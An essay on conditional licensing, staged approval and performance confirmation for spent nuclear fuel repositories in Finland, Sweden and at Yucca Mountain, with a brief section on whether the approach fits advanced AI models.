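# Performance confirmation and conditional licensing of long-lived facilities, and whether the model fits advanced AI

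## Approving a facility whose safety cannot be proved in advance

Conditional approval is permission that lasts only while its holder meets stated conditions, such as monitoring a facility and reassessing its safety at intervals. Governments use it for facilities that must stay safe for longer than anyone can test them. Reactors and underground carbon dioxide stores are subject to some form of it, but the clearest example is a repository for spent nuclear fuel, because it must work for far longer than people can monitor it.

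Spent fuel is uranium fuel that a reactor has used up. It is intensely radioactive when it leaves the reactor, and in Finland it sits in pools of water beside the reactors for 20 to 50 years, according to OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026). A geological repository is a network of tunnels deep in rock where an operator buries such waste permanently. Onkalo, at Olkiluoto on Finland's Baltic coast, is the first in the world to receive an operating licence for spent fuel. The Finnish company Posiva built it, and the government licensed it in October 2026, but Posiva cannot start operating it until the regulator has inspected it, according to World Nuclear News's *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva expects to bury fuel there until the 2120s, then fill in and close the tunnels.

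That leaves about a hundred years to examine the repository from the inside. Its builders aim for at least 100,000 years of safe storage, and perhaps a million, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). Inspections can therefore cover at most about a thousandth of that period.

The hazard declines over that time. Lauri Parviainen, a chemist at Posiva, said in AFP's *In Finland, radioactive spent nuclear fuel soon to be buried underground* (2026) that the fuel will stay highly radioactive for tens of thousands of years, and that after 100,000 years it will be at about the level of the ore it came from. Jarkko Kyllonen, who has assessed scenarios up to a million years ahead for the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, told AFP that the first 10,000 years are very important for keeping the canisters intact. He named corrosion of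 the copper and earthquakes during future ice ages as the main long-term risks. The government will have to decide whether to seal the tunnels before anyone can observe how a canister holds up during an ice age.

### Barriers, closure and the safety case

Onkalo relies on nested barriers. A barrier is a material, structure or natural feature that stops or substantially slows the release of radioactive atoms from the waste, or the movement of water or those atoms out of the repository. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2001) adopted roughly this definition in its rule for a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada.

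The innermost barrier at Onkalo is the canister. Its cast-iron core carries the load and holds the fuel in position, and a copper shell 5 centimetres thick slows corrosion. Each canister goes into its own hole in the bedrock. The first disposal hole Posiva drilled is 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide, according to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository* (2026). Bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, surrounds the canister and closes the gap to the rock. More swelling clay fills the tunnel, and a plug of steel-reinforced concrete closes it off. About 430 metres of rock lie above these barriers.

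Permanent closure means backfilling and sealing the whole repository, after which its safety no longer depends on human action. A state may still guard the site, and at Yucca Mountain the NRC would require an oversight programme to keep people from breaching the barriers. But nobody goes back down to maintain the barriers, so closure is the decision that most needs to be right.

NRC's *§ 63.101 Purpose and nature of findings* states that proof of a repository's safety after closure "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word", because of uncertainties in how the rock, the surface environment and the engineered barriers will evolve. The NRC instead requires a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will meet its limits. NRC's *§ 63.304 Reasonable expectation* defines this as less than absolute proof, based on the full record before the commission. The applicant builds that record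 mainly from predictive models, supported by limited data from field and laboratory tests, site monitoring and natural analogues, which are old natural systems that resemble some part of the repository.

The NRC first proposed "reasonable assurance", the phrase it uses for operating facilities. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets the radiation limits for the site, objected that the phrase now led analysts to use worst-case values for every important quantity, so their calculations described a situation with little or no chance of occurring. The NRC replied that it had never meant this, but it adopted the EPA's phrase for the period after closure. It kept "reasonable assurance" for the years of operation, when a licensee is present and in control. The reasoning is sound, but the result is a little uncomfortable, because the standard the EPA regarded as more flexible governs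 the period when no operator will be there to correct a mistake.

In place of proof, the operator can offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a facility or system is safe enough for a stated use. For waste disposal, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) includes the suitability of the site, the design, the construction and operation, the assessment of radiation risks and the quality of the safety work itself. *PRISM components and Approaches*, by Bruno and Nys, quotes a definition from the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. That definition centres on the difficult claim that the repository will be safe after closure and beyond the time when anyone can rely on active control.

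The licensing basis is the set of assumptions, models and limits that a regulator relied on when it granted a licence. It overlaps with the safety case, but the operator revises the safety case as it digs and learns more, while the licensing basis stays fixed at what the regulator accepted. Later measurements should be compared with the licensing basis, because no result could count against the assumptions if the operator were free to change them as results came in.

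### The five parts of conditional approval

A conditional approval that does its job has five parts:

1. a written prediction of how the facility will behave;
2. a measurement that could contradict the prediction;
3. a date or a hold point at which someone compares the two;
4. an authority able to act on the result;
5. a way back if the result is bad.

A hold point is a stage that the operator may not pass without a separate decision by the regulator. According to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A step-wise review*, the operator of Sweden's planned spent fuel repository holds a government licence but still needs the authority's separate approval before construction, trial operation and routine operation. At each step, the operator must show that the assumptions behind the licence remain relevant, which amounts to a comparison with the licensing basis.

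Parviainen told AFP that "if the bentonite stays in place, we are safe". Suppose an operator predicted, based on that idea, that within 20 years the clay around each canister will press against the rock with at least a stated force. The operator fits pressure sensors around a group of test canisters. In year 20, the regulator compares the readings with the prediction before any canister goes into a new set of tunnels. The regulator can refuse to let the operator use those tunnels, and the operator has kept the machinery for lifting canisters out again.

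Without the written prediction, the engineers can explain a low reading in year 20 by saying afterwards that they expected something of the sort. If the sensors record only the temperature at the tunnel mouth, they may give the same readings whether the clay is good or bad, in which case twenty years of reassuring data would be no evidence that the clay is good. Without the date, the comparison can always be postponed for another year of results. Posiva plans to bury up to 60 canisters a year at full operation, so ten years of waiting would put up to 600 more canisters into clay that nobody has checked. If the regulator has the power only to publish an opinion, the operator can keep burying canisters after the fault is known. And if the operator has scrapped its lifting machinery, the regulator can stop the next canister but has no remedy for those already in the rock.

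A regulator's power to revoke a licence is easy to confuse with the ability to remove the danger, because in ordinary licensing the two come together. Taking away a driver's licence, for example, also removes most of the danger. But a nuclear facility remains hazardous after its licence is revoked, so someone still has to look after it. IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2025), a draft guide that covers reactors and fuel plants but not waste repositories, allows licences to run for a fixed term, for one stage of a facility's life or indefinitely, and to be suspended or revoked. It also says that a company whose licence has lapsed or been revoked should normally keep the prime responsibility for safety.

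The five parts are also not equally easy to supply. A legislature can establish a date and an authority by law, and it can require an operator to write down its predictions. But it cannot guarantee a measurement that reveals a slow fault early, because that depends on how the fault develops, and it can secure a way back only if engineers have left one in the design. A scheme of approval can therefore have all its deadlines and powers in place and still be unable to detect or undo the failure that matters most.

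### Three alternatives

Conditional approval is laborious, and a government could do something simpler.

A regulator could examine the facility once, give final approval and leave it alone. The best argument for this is that enforcing licence conditions for a century requires competent regulators, solvent operators and governments that still care throughout, and these may well be no easier to predict than rock. Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, named the stability of Finnish society and a predictable environment for the company's work as prerequisites for its licence, according to World Nuclear News. A country that has both today might sensibly want to finish the job while it does. This view gets some support from the IAEA's principle that the generations that produce the waste must find and apply a solution, and must not leave an undue burden to later ones.

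A regulator that approves a facility only once makes that decision when it knows least. The NRC adopted staged licensing for Yucca Mountain for this reason. The commission pointed out that knowledge at the time of construction would clearly be less than at later stages, and that the applicant might, for example, have 50 years of operation followed by 50 years of monitoring to gather more. Under a single approval, the operator can still collect that information, but nobody has a duty to use it.

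A government could also refuse permission until the operator proves the facility safe. Tapani Veistola, director of the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation, told AFP that "no one can guarantee the safety of Onkalo for thousands of years". The American commissioners agree with him on this but disagree about what follows from it. The case for refusal is strong, because an operator who proceeds without proof is risking the safety of people not yet born, who cannot consent to the risk of a leak and may have no way to reverse it.

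But the fuel already exists. Countries keep most of it in temporary storage, which needs staff, money and upkeep for as long as it lasts. Waiting for a proof that nobody can supply would mean keeping the fuel there permanently and leaving later generations the burden that the IAEA's principle forbids. The agency also rejects the demand for proof, because it considers complete containment forever neither practicable nor necessary for waste whose hazard declines. These replies hold for repositories but are much weaker for a facility that would create a new hazard, such as a reactor, because a government can avoid that hazard by refusing to approve the facility.

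Finally, a government could let operators build without prior approval and make them pay for any damage. The main argument for liability is that the operator usually understands its plant better than any official does. If it expects to pay for the harm, it has a reason to look for the cheapest effective precautions, including ones no official would have thought to require. Useful projects can also go ahead without forecasts for a licensing board or years of waiting for a permit.

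Liability works only if harm arrives soon enough for a court to trace it to a company that can still pay. A leak in the year 12,000 would meet neither condition. In Finland, responsibility for the fuel also passes to the state after closure, so the company that designed the barriers will no longer be responsible for the fuel inside them. Liability can still serve as one licence condition among others. The IAEA's draft guide lists nuclear liability insurance among the subjects that licence conditions should cover where appropriate, along with maintenance, emergency planning and periodic safety review.

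### The same question for AI models

An advanced AI model is a computer program that can carry out many different tasks, such as writing software or operating other programs. Its developer is the company or laboratory that trains it on very large amounts of data, rather than writing out its rules, and decides who may use it. The trained model consists of a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run it.

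The question arises for advanced AI models because a developer can test a model only for a limited time and in a limited range of situations, and people then use it in ways that no tester tried. The developer, too, has to argue from partial evidence about conditions that nobody has observed. The idea of a safety case carries over to AI, since ICRPaedia's *Safety case* (2019) defines it for any "system", not only for repositories. It is less clear that the five parts carry over. A developer that has published its model weights may be unable to withdraw the model, because it cannot collect the copies. Refusing approval until safety is proved is also a more serious alternative for AI than for spent fuel, because a model that nobody has trained endangers no one, although a developer that holds back has no assurance that its competitors will do the same.

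## Licensing in steps: the Finnish and Swedish spent-fuel repositories

Finland and Sweden both plan to bury their spent fuel deep in hard rock, in copper canisters surrounded by clay. Both split the approval into steps, but they put different bodies in charge of them. In Sweden, the bodies in charge gave the government different answers on whether SKB, the company planning the repository, had shown that the copper would last.

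### Finland's four steps

The first step in Finland was a political decision in principle, a finding that the project was in line with the overall good of society. The government issued it on 21 December 2000, and Parliament upheld it on 18 May 2001. These dates come from a ministry press release reposted by Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2015). In January 2002 the government extended the decision to fuel from a further reactor, Olkiluoto 3, and Parliament agreed that May. Posiva started digging in 2004 with STUK supervising, according to NordenBladet. The tunnels were at first an underground research facility and are now part of the repository, so Posiva began digging part of its repository more than ten years before it had a licence to build one.

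That licence came on 12 November 2015. Posiva had applied for it at the end of 2012, according to Nagra's *High-level waste*, and in February 2015 STUK had concluded that Posiva could build the repository safely. The licence allowed Posiva to build the disposal tunnels and a surface encapsulation plant, where machines would seal the fuel into canisters. The government also specified some of what Posiva would have to submit at the next step. World Nuclear News' *Licence granted for Finnish used fuel repository* lists analyses of the environmental effects, the transport risks, the retrievability of the fuel and any changes to the project. At the time, Posiva expected to start operating in 2023.

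Posiva applied for its operating licence on 30 December 2021. Authorities, organisations and members of the public could comment on the application during 2022, according to the Finnish economy ministry, TEM (2026). The government decides whether to grant the licence, but it can do so only if STUK's statement is favourable. STUK gave a favourable statement on 4 August 2026, and the government granted the licence on 22 October, as Posiva announced the same day in *Historiallinen päätös* (2026). Posiva may now dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, which will fill about 3,300 canisters.

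Before Posiva can start, STUK must still inspect the facility under section 20 of the Nuclear Energy Act and confirm, in a separate decision, that it meets every safety requirement for starting. Posiva also has tests to finish. In August its chief executive was aiming for readiness by the end of 2026, but in October the company said it had no exact timetable, according to dpa-AFX's *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager* (2026). No spent fuel had been placed in the rock by 23 October 2026. Posiva had begun drilling the first canister hole on 26 August, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo* (2026). That was three weeks after STUK's favourable statement and eight weeks before the government granted the licence.

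The licence runs to the end of 2070, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026), but Posiva expects to go on burying fuel until the 2120s. If it buried its canisters at an even rate over a century, about 1,450 would be underground by the end of 2070. A later government will have to decide again before the work is half done, though that decision may be narrower than the one in 2026. Under a new nuclear energy bill, the holder could have an operating licence extended if it meets conditions set in law, according to a parliamentary committee's report, Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026). The bill would also remove technical safety questions from the government's licence and leave them to the ministry and STUK.

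### The delay over the clay

The ministry originally asked STUK to submit its statement by the end of 2023. It extended the deadline three times, finally to the end of June 2026, and STUK missed that deadline too. The statement came two years and seven months after the original deadline. At one point STUK had said it was on track to finish "well before the end of the year", according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator in final stages of Finnish repository licence review*.

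In *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* (December 2025), STUK attributed part of the delay to changes Posiva had made to the disposal system during STUK's review. Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plans with another, and STUK still had to assess the effect on long-term safety. Test results for one clay do not automatically hold for another. Posiva had to show the effects of its changes and that the repository still met the requirements. STUK would not begin its overall safety assessment until it had received and processed the final safety report, the technical limits for operation and the remaining analyses behind the safety case.

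This is good evidence that a regulator can enforce a hold point despite pressure to proceed. By 2025 the project had been under way for four decades, Posiva had built most of the facility, and the ministry kept setting dates for STUK's statement, but STUK still waited for the analysis. It helped that the ministry had asked for the statement by each date only "if possible", and that the government could not license the repository without it. If the law had treated a missed deadline as consent, Posiva would have passed this step at the end of 2023, before STUK had finished assessing the clay.

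This evidence is limited, though, because STUK was declining to judge an unfinished file. The file was unfinished partly because of Posiva's own changes. Asking for another analysis is easier for a regulator than telling an applicant that a complete file is not good enough, and STUK has not had to do the latter at Onkalo.

STUK also had the staff to ask the questions. Its employees and outside experts have put more than 250 person-years into the project since 2000, equivalent to roughly ten people working full time for 26 years. A regulator with the same veto but without that capacity might have been unable to tell whether the new clay mattered.

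### What Posiva owes by 2036

STUK proposed three conditions for the operating licence, according to its *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026). Posiva should carry out its first periodic safety review, a full reassessment of the facility, within ten years of the licence. By the same deadline, it should update the long-term safety case to match the disposal system it actually brings into use. Before it builds a separate repository for low- and intermediate-level waste at the site, it should send STUK detailed plans and a safety case for that repository.

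The first two conditions are in the licence as granted. World Nuclear News reported that Posiva has ten years, until October 2036, to give STUK both the review and the revised safety case. Its account does not mention the third condition or the wording about matching the system in use, but it does give limits on the volume of low- and intermediate-level waste.

The second condition requires Posiva to bring the safety case into line with the system in use, so the present version presumably does not describe that system in every detail. STUK has found that the facility meets the legal requirements, so it evidently does not see the differences as a reason to wait. But Posiva could be burying canisters for most of a decade before the updated safety case is due. At the planned maximum of 60 a year, it could have placed nearly a fifth of all its canisters by 2036.

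There is a reasonable case for this approach. Antti Tynkkynen, who leads STUK's oversight of the project, said that the start of operation will provide the first experience anywhere of how the plans, methods and systems for such a repository work in practice. Posiva can learn some things only by installing real canisters, and if it revised its safety case in 2027, it would have little of that experience to draw on. STUK also keeps its powers in the meantime. According to the ministry, it can require corrections and safety improvements during operation.

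The licence conditions, as STUK announced them, set a date and require documents, but they do not specify a result that would count as failure, such as a clay pressure or corrosion rate at which Posiva would have to stop. STUK may well have such values in its technical rules or in the limits for operation, but the licence conditions alone would let Posiva meet the 2036 deadline with a safety case adjusted to fit whatever it found. The review is therefore a test only if STUK compares the new version with the one it accepted in 2026.

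### Sweden's two tracks

Sweden's nuclear power companies formed SKB in the 1970s to manage their waste. SKB plans to put about 6,000 canisters in a repository at Forsmark, on the coast north of Stockholm. It needed permission under two laws at once. The regulator, SSM, examined the plan under the Nuclear Activities Act, and the Land and Environment Court examined it under the Environmental Code. Both advised the government, which made the decision. SSM handles most of the remaining steps.

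| Step | Who decides | What SKB may then do | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licence | Government, on SSM's advice | Enter SSM's stepwise review | Yes, 27 January 2022 |
| Environmental permit | Land and Environment Court, once the government has found the project permissible | Start building above ground | Yes, October 2024 |
| Construction | SSM | Excavate rock | Under review in August 2025 |
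| Trial operation | SSM | Operate on a trial basis | Still to come |
| Routine operation | SSM | Operate routinely | Still to come |
| Closure | Government | Seal the repository | Still to come |

SKB must submit an updated safety assessment before each of the later steps. The main step Sweden adds to the Finnish process is the one between trial and routine operation, which is somewhat like the pilot phase France plans for its own repository. SSM can then review how the facility has run before it lets SKB go further. In Finland, once STUK has cleared the start of operation, the next fixed date in the licence is 2036.

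SKB said in August 2025 that SSM was reviewing the safety analysis needed for construction, and that SKB could not excavate rock at Forsmark until SSM approved. *Endlagersuche in Skandinavien*, an April 2026 article in the German newspaper taz, reported that builders were working on a huge tunnel system there. However, the article mentions no approval by SSM, and the environmental permit already allowed SKB to build on the surface, so the article is weak evidence that SSM has approved.

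### The dispute over copper

SKB relies on a 5-centimetre copper shell, as thick as Onkalo's, to resist corrosion. Some corrosion experts doubt that it will and fear leaks after as little as 100 years, according to taz. To last 100,000 years, the shell can lose no more than 0.0005 millimetres a year on average. If it thinned evenly, it would have to lose at least 0.5 millimetres a year, a thousand times as much, to fail within a century.

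Thinning at that speed would be obvious on test pieces within a few years. A pit or a crack is harder to detect, because it can go through the metal in one place while the rest of the surface still looks sound. SKB also could not wait for a leak, because it plans to place its last canister in about 2090 and then seal the repository, and a canister buried today would not be 100 years old until 2126.

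In January 2018 SSM recommended that the government grant the licence. The court accepted much of the application, including the site, the rock, the clay and the encapsulation plant. But it asked for more evidence on the canister and on long-term safety, and for a decision on who would be responsible after closure. SKB's managing director, Eva Halldén, conceded that the company had been unable to fully answer the court's questions about the copper. She pointed out that SSM, the government's expert authority, had found that SKB "has the potential to meet the legislative requirements".

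SKB's *Two statements on the Spent Fuel Repository* gives a partly procedural explanation for the split between SSM and the court. The two bodies applied different laws. SSM licenses in several steps and receives a new safety analysis at each one, while the court had to say yes or no based on the documents before it. SKB's licensing manager, Helene Åhsberg, said the company had always planned to produce the canister material for its preliminary safety analysis and would now produce it sooner.

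This explanation is plausible, and it means that both bodies could have been right. The same evidence can be enough to justify another stage of work but too little to justify burying 6,000 canisters. But an early finding that SKB has the potential to meet the requirements is much weaker than a finding that it meets them. This does no harm as long as a later step establishes whether SKB meets them. If that question is left open at every step, it will still be unanswered when the repository is full.

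The government granted the licence four years later. The court issued the environmental permit in 2024, but this does not show that it had changed its mind about copper, because the government had already found the project permissible and the court's task was to set the conditions. Amendments to the nuclear law in 2020 answered the court's question about responsibility by making clear that the state takes over once SKB has sealed the repository. They also required a special government permit for closure.

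The copper question now belongs in the safety analysis that SSM is reviewing. This is a good time to address it, because SKB has not yet excavated the repository and no fuel is underground. SSM should decide during this review, rather than during trial operation, what evidence on pitting and cracking it will accept.

### Whether sunk investment weakens the later steps

Staged licensing assumes that a regulator can still refuse late in the process. Critics can argue that this is unrealistic, because the operator has spent more money by each step and nobody would turn down a finished repository.

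Plenty of evidence from both countries supports them. Posiva dug its research tunnels before it had a construction licence, and then made them part of the repository. ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026) reports that building took more than twenty years and cost an estimated 1 billion euros, though Posiva has not disclosed the figure. In June 2025, while SSM was still reviewing whether SKB could excavate, SKB announced an agreement with the construction company Implenia for the access routes and the first underground parts of the Forsmark repository. Even in 2018, with the court's questions open, Halldén said in SKB's *The Land and Environment Court’s statement in the environmental licensing process* that the company was certain the government would approve once SKB had submitted the documents SSM wanted.

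A careful decision-maker ignores sunk costs, since that money is gone whatever is decided. But past spending also changes what the remaining options cost, which is harder to ignore. Suppose two repository designs would each cost 1 billion euros, and the second is safer by an amount the government values at 200 million. Before anyone builds, the government should choose the second. Once the first exists, switching would cost another billion for a gain worth 200 million, so the government should keep the first. The government can therefore reason correctly at each step and still accept a repository it would have rejected at the start.

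A fixed legal standard is the best protection against this. STUK had to find that Onkalo meets the safety requirements in the Nuclear Energy Act and Decree, and the money already spent on tunnels does not change those requirements. If the law in the example had required the second design's level of safety, the government could not have kept the first. It also helps that Finnish nuclear companies must pay for their own waste and have paid into a state fund for this since 1988, so the financial loss from a refusal would fall mainly on Posiva's owners and not on STUK. Still, somebody has to judge whether the evidence shows that a repository meets the standard, and pressure can influence that judgement even if the standard stays the same.

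The Finnish delay is the best evidence against the critics, because STUK held out when the investment was close to its peak. But STUK only waited, which is much easier for everyone than refusing. No authority in either country has issued a final refusal for one of these repositories at any step. Investment may have kept the projects going, or the applicants may have repaired their cases before the authorities had to refuse them. Posiva's extra work on the clay fits the second explanation quite well. The record can't really settle which explanation is right, and only the refusal of a finished facility would show that the last steps are as genuine a test as the first.

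The objection is therefore partly right, and it gives a government a reason to ask the most doubtful questions first, as far as it can. But Posiva could not have learned how the rock at Olkiluoto behaves at 430 metres without digging down to it, so some of the spending that makes refusal harder was also needed to decide whether to refuse. SKB, by contrast, can test copper in a laboratory before it excavates anything.

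## Performance confirmation under the Yucca Mountain rule

The Finnish licence sets a date for Posiva's next safety case, but its conditions don't specify any result that would count as failure. By contrast, the American rule for Yucca Mountain requires the operator to write down the conditions it expects underground, measure the actual conditions and compare the two. The NRC calls this performance confirmation. The tests and monitoring continue until closure and check whether the assumptions behind a repository licence hold.

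The US Department of Energy (DOE) would operate the site. In its environmental impact statement, it proposed putting the waste in tunnels at least 200 metres below the surface and at least 160 metres above the water table (*Yucca EIS Volume1 Chap2*, 2025). Much of the case for the site therefore depends on how little water reaches the waste.

### The four sections of Subpart F

The requirements are in Subpart F of Part 63 of the NRC's regulations. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online code, under the title *Performance Confirmation Program*.

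Section 63.131 requires DOE to collect data that indicate, "where practicable", whether conditions underground stay within the limits assumed in the licensing review, and whether the natural and engineered barriers are working as intended. DOE must start while it is still studying the site and continue until permanent closure. It must record baseline conditions before digging and hot waste change them, and its measurements may not damage the repository.

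Section 63.132 covers the rock and the design. DOE must list in a plan the specific quantities it will observe, and must keep measuring, testing and mapping throughout construction and operation. It must compare the results with the original design bases and assumptions in the licensing basis, not with later revisions. If it finds significant differences, it must determine whether the design or construction methods need to change, and report the differences, their importance and its recommendations to the NRC.

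Section 63.133 requires DOE to test engineered parts early in construction, such as borehole and shaft seals, backfill, and drip shields (covers that keep water off the waste containers). DOE must also test how the hot containers, the rock and the water affect one another. It must test any backfill before permanent backfilling starts, and the seals before it seals shafts at full scale. These requirements are close to hold points, but the section sets no pass mark and does not require an NRC decision before the next step.

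Section 63.134 requires DOE to monitor waste packages, meaning the waste together with its containers. The monitored packages and their environment must be representative of the packages DOE buries and the conditions they are buried in. DOE must also run laboratory experiments on the packages' internal condition. The monitoring must continue "as long as practical" up to closure.

### One reading, followed through the rule

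Suppose DOE wants to confirm its estimate of seepage, the water that drips from the rock into a tunnel. The table follows a single reading. The figures are invented, except for the radiation dose limit of 0.15 millisieverts a year, which the NRC adopted in 2001.

| Step | What happens | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed range | DOE designs for up to 10 litres a year per metre of tunnel | § 63.2, definition of design bases |
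| Baseline | DOE measures 2 litres before any waste arrives | § 63.131(d) |
| Measurement | DOE measures 14 litres in year 30 | § 63.132(a) |
| Comparison | The reading is 40 per cent above the top of the range | § 63.132(d) |
| Significance | DOE recalculates the future dose, which rises from 0.05 to 0.09 millisieverts a year | § 63.132(d) |
| Report | DOE tells the NRC about the difference and recommends a response | § 63.132(d) |

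The assumption has failed, but the calculated dose is still below the limit. DOE could recommend no change, and Subpart F would let it keep bringing in waste while the NRC considered the report. That may well be the right outcome, because an unexpected amount of water is not necessarily dangerous.

The recalculation is the weak point. DOE estimates the dose with a performance assessment, a set of models that follow water and radioactive atoms from the waste to a hypothetical person living nearby. If DOE underestimated the seepage because its model of the rock was wrong, entering 14 litres into the same model could still give too low a dose. The programme is supposed to catch this kind of error too. LeCain, Snell and colleagues (2006), in *Development of the Performance Confirmation Program at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, describe it as a way to evaluate the assumptions, data and analyses behind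 the models of flow and transport. But to catch the error, someone at DOE has to treat the reading as evidence about the model as well as a new input.

DOE could not freely switch to a model that gave more favorable results. Under § 63.44 of eCFR's *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain* (2001), DOE needs an amendment before it departs from a method of evaluation used in its safety analysis. It may change parts of the method without one only if the results are conservative or essentially the same. This protects the original comparison quite well, although it does not require DOE to abandon a model that has started to fail.

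### What the text leaves open

Under the phrase "where practicable", DOE need not make measurements it cannot reasonably make. This is reasonable because DOE may not weaken the repository in order to monitor it, and a cable through a seal, for example, could let water in. But the phrase applies equally to a minor quantity and to one on which the whole safety case depends. If DOE can't measure a quantity that important, the NRC should presumably ask for a larger safety margin, but Subpart F does not require it to.

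Subpart F also does not define "significant", so DOE makes the first judgement about whether a difference is worth reporting under § 63.132. Other provisions limit this discretion. During construction, DOE must report any site data outside the predicted limits on which it based the design, whether or not the difference is significant. It must also promptly report any deficiency in the site, design or construction that could affect safety at any future time if uncorrected. Separately, DOE has two working days to notify the NRC of information with significant implications for public health, but it violates this requirement only if it has itself identified the information as significant and then fails to notify the NRC.

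The rule also sets no threshold at which DOE must stop. Under Subpart B, which covers licences, the NRC can revoke, suspend or modify the licence for cause, and can demand written statements from DOE to help it decide. The NRC must also include any licence conditions it considers necessary for health and safety. It could therefore set a trigger, such as a seepage rate above which no more waste may enter a tunnel, but it does not have to. Section 63.43 lists categories of condition covering the waste and its packaging, how densely DOE may store the waste, related tests and inspections, access to the site, and administration.

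The case for an automatic trigger is strong, despite its drawbacks, because the NRC could set it before DOE had spent decades filling the tunnels. The Finnish and Swedish projects show how much harder it becomes to refuse permission once the money is spent. However, engineers would have to choose the threshold before they had much experience of the repository, and a harmless reading above it could halt work for months. The trigger could be limited to stopping new waste, and only until the NRC had answered DOE's report.

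DOE must apply for a licence amendment before permanent closure, and must include the relevant confirmation data in an updated performance assessment. This is a proper hold point, but it could be very far off. According to DOE's *Yucca EIS Volume1 Chap4* (2026), the time from the start of construction to final closure would be 115 to 341 years, depending on how DOE ran the repository. Part 63 sets no date for a full reassessment between the licence to receive waste and the closure application, whereas Posiva must complete one within ten years.

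Performance confirmation ends at closure. DOE must describe a post-closure monitoring programme, but the NRC's oversight ends when it terminates the licence. DOE would then be the only federal authority responsible for the site and would have no regulator to report to.

### The NRC's reasons

The NRC's proposal for Part 63, *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Proposed Geologic Repository* (1999), says little about why the agency wanted Subpart F. It notes only that the provisions were similar to those in Part 60, an older rule for repositories in general. It gives much fuller reasons for another change that made confirmation more important.

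Part 60 set numerical limits for individual parts of a repository as well as for the whole. In 1995 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences advised against setting limits on individual parts for Yucca Mountain. It argued that the performance of the total system was what mattered, and that such limits might lead to a worse design overall. The NRC followed this advice. Some commenters then worried that the new rule relied too heavily on a single performance assessment. In its 2001 reply, the NRC said that an effective confirmation programme would partly address their concern.

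Confirmation therefore replaced some of the functions of the old numerical limits, which makes the lack of a trigger a bigger problem. A repository can fail a numerical limit, but a comparison under Subpart F can only lead to a report. The loss is smaller than it looks, though, because DOE would also have had to rely on models to show that it met many of the old limits.

DOE wanted a narrower programme that concentrated on verifying the performance assessment. It argued that money and attention should go to the quantities that contribute most to the repository's performance and to the uncertainty about it. The NRC refused because the programme also had to confirm conditions that matter before closure, such as DOE's ability to retrieve the waste. Another reason to refuse is that a programme that measures only quantities in the performance assessment model will probably miss any process the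 model leaves out.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, wanted the NRC to delete §§ 63.132 to 63.134 as too prescriptive. The NRC kept the sections but loosened them. It dropped a minimum list of quantities DOE had to measure, allowed design tests outside the repository, and required a backfill test only if DOE decided to use backfill. It explained that the design was still changing, so a fixed list might become incomplete or include measurements that were no longer technically justified.

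This is a fair argument against a fixed list, but it leaves DOE to propose the checks on itself. As a safeguard, the NRC reviews the plan as part of the licence application. The public can also see what DOE chose, which would have been harder if the NRC had deleted the sections.

Another commenter feared that monitoring waste packages could grow into a huge and costly test programme, because the section stated no objectives. The NRC replied that continued monitoring was appropriate because DOE had based the assumed long life of the package materials on short-term experiments. It accepted that costs needed reasonable limits and left the details to DOE. The EPA asked the NRC to state explicitly that the updated assessment at closure must include confirmation data, and the NRC agreed. Without that change, DOE might have collected measurements for a century and still applied to close the repository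 based on its old assumptions.

### How DOE chose twenty activities

DOE described its programme in the application it filed in 2008, DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository License Application Safety Analysis Report* (2008). Its specialists began with more than 300 combinations of a quantity and a way to measure it. They rated each combination on three criteria:

- how strongly the quantity affects a barrier or the whole repository;
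- how confident they already were in their knowledge of it;
- how accurately the proposed test would measure it.

Managers set the weight of each criterion, and DOE calculated an overall score for each combination and roughly estimated its cost. After several rounds of review, 20 activities remained, some of which DOE had included to meet specific requirements in Subpart F.

The accuracy criterion is sensible, because DOE shouldn't buy useless instruments, but it can favor quantities that are easy to measure over ones that matter more. Suppose a slow form of corrosion matters a great deal, but nobody understands it well and no instrument can detect it within a century. It would score badly on accuracy, and a less important quantity with a good instrument could take its place. The resulting 20 activities therefore don't necessarily address the 20 largest doubts about the site.

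One activity is corrosion testing of package materials, which DOE started in the laboratory while it was studying the site and planned to continue for as long as practicable before closure. These tests can begin decades before any waste arrives and can reveal a material that corrodes faster than expected, but they cannot show whether laboratory conditions match those in a filled tunnel.

Four other activities address that problem. They depend on a "thermally accelerated drift", a tunnel where DOE would let the effects of heat develop faster than in the ordinary tunnels. DOE would monitor the nearby rock, the environment inside the tunnel and the tunnel's response to heat and stress, and would test samples from the tunnel for corrosion. This could reveal some problems years earlier, provided that faster heating causes the same kinds of damage as slow heating.

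DOE put off setting limits for most of these measurements. Each activity was to have its own test plan, with "condition limits" to identify results that differed significantly from the baseline. These limits would largely settle what "significant" means, which the rule leaves undefined. But by 2008 DOE had written only three of the 20 plans. They covered earthquakes, precipitation and the effects of construction, and none of these activities tests the waste packages.

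DOE also planned to reassess the list periodically, and to add, reduce or delete activities as its knowledge changed. It had reviewed the list twice by the time of the application. The 2005 review added no activities but changed the tests of the waste material to cover volcanic scenarios, and the 2007–2008 review also added none. This flexibility is useful when the question behind a test has been settled. It would be dangerous if DOE could drop a test because the readings were unwelcome, so the NRC would need to examine deletions at least as closely as additions.

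### The drip shields

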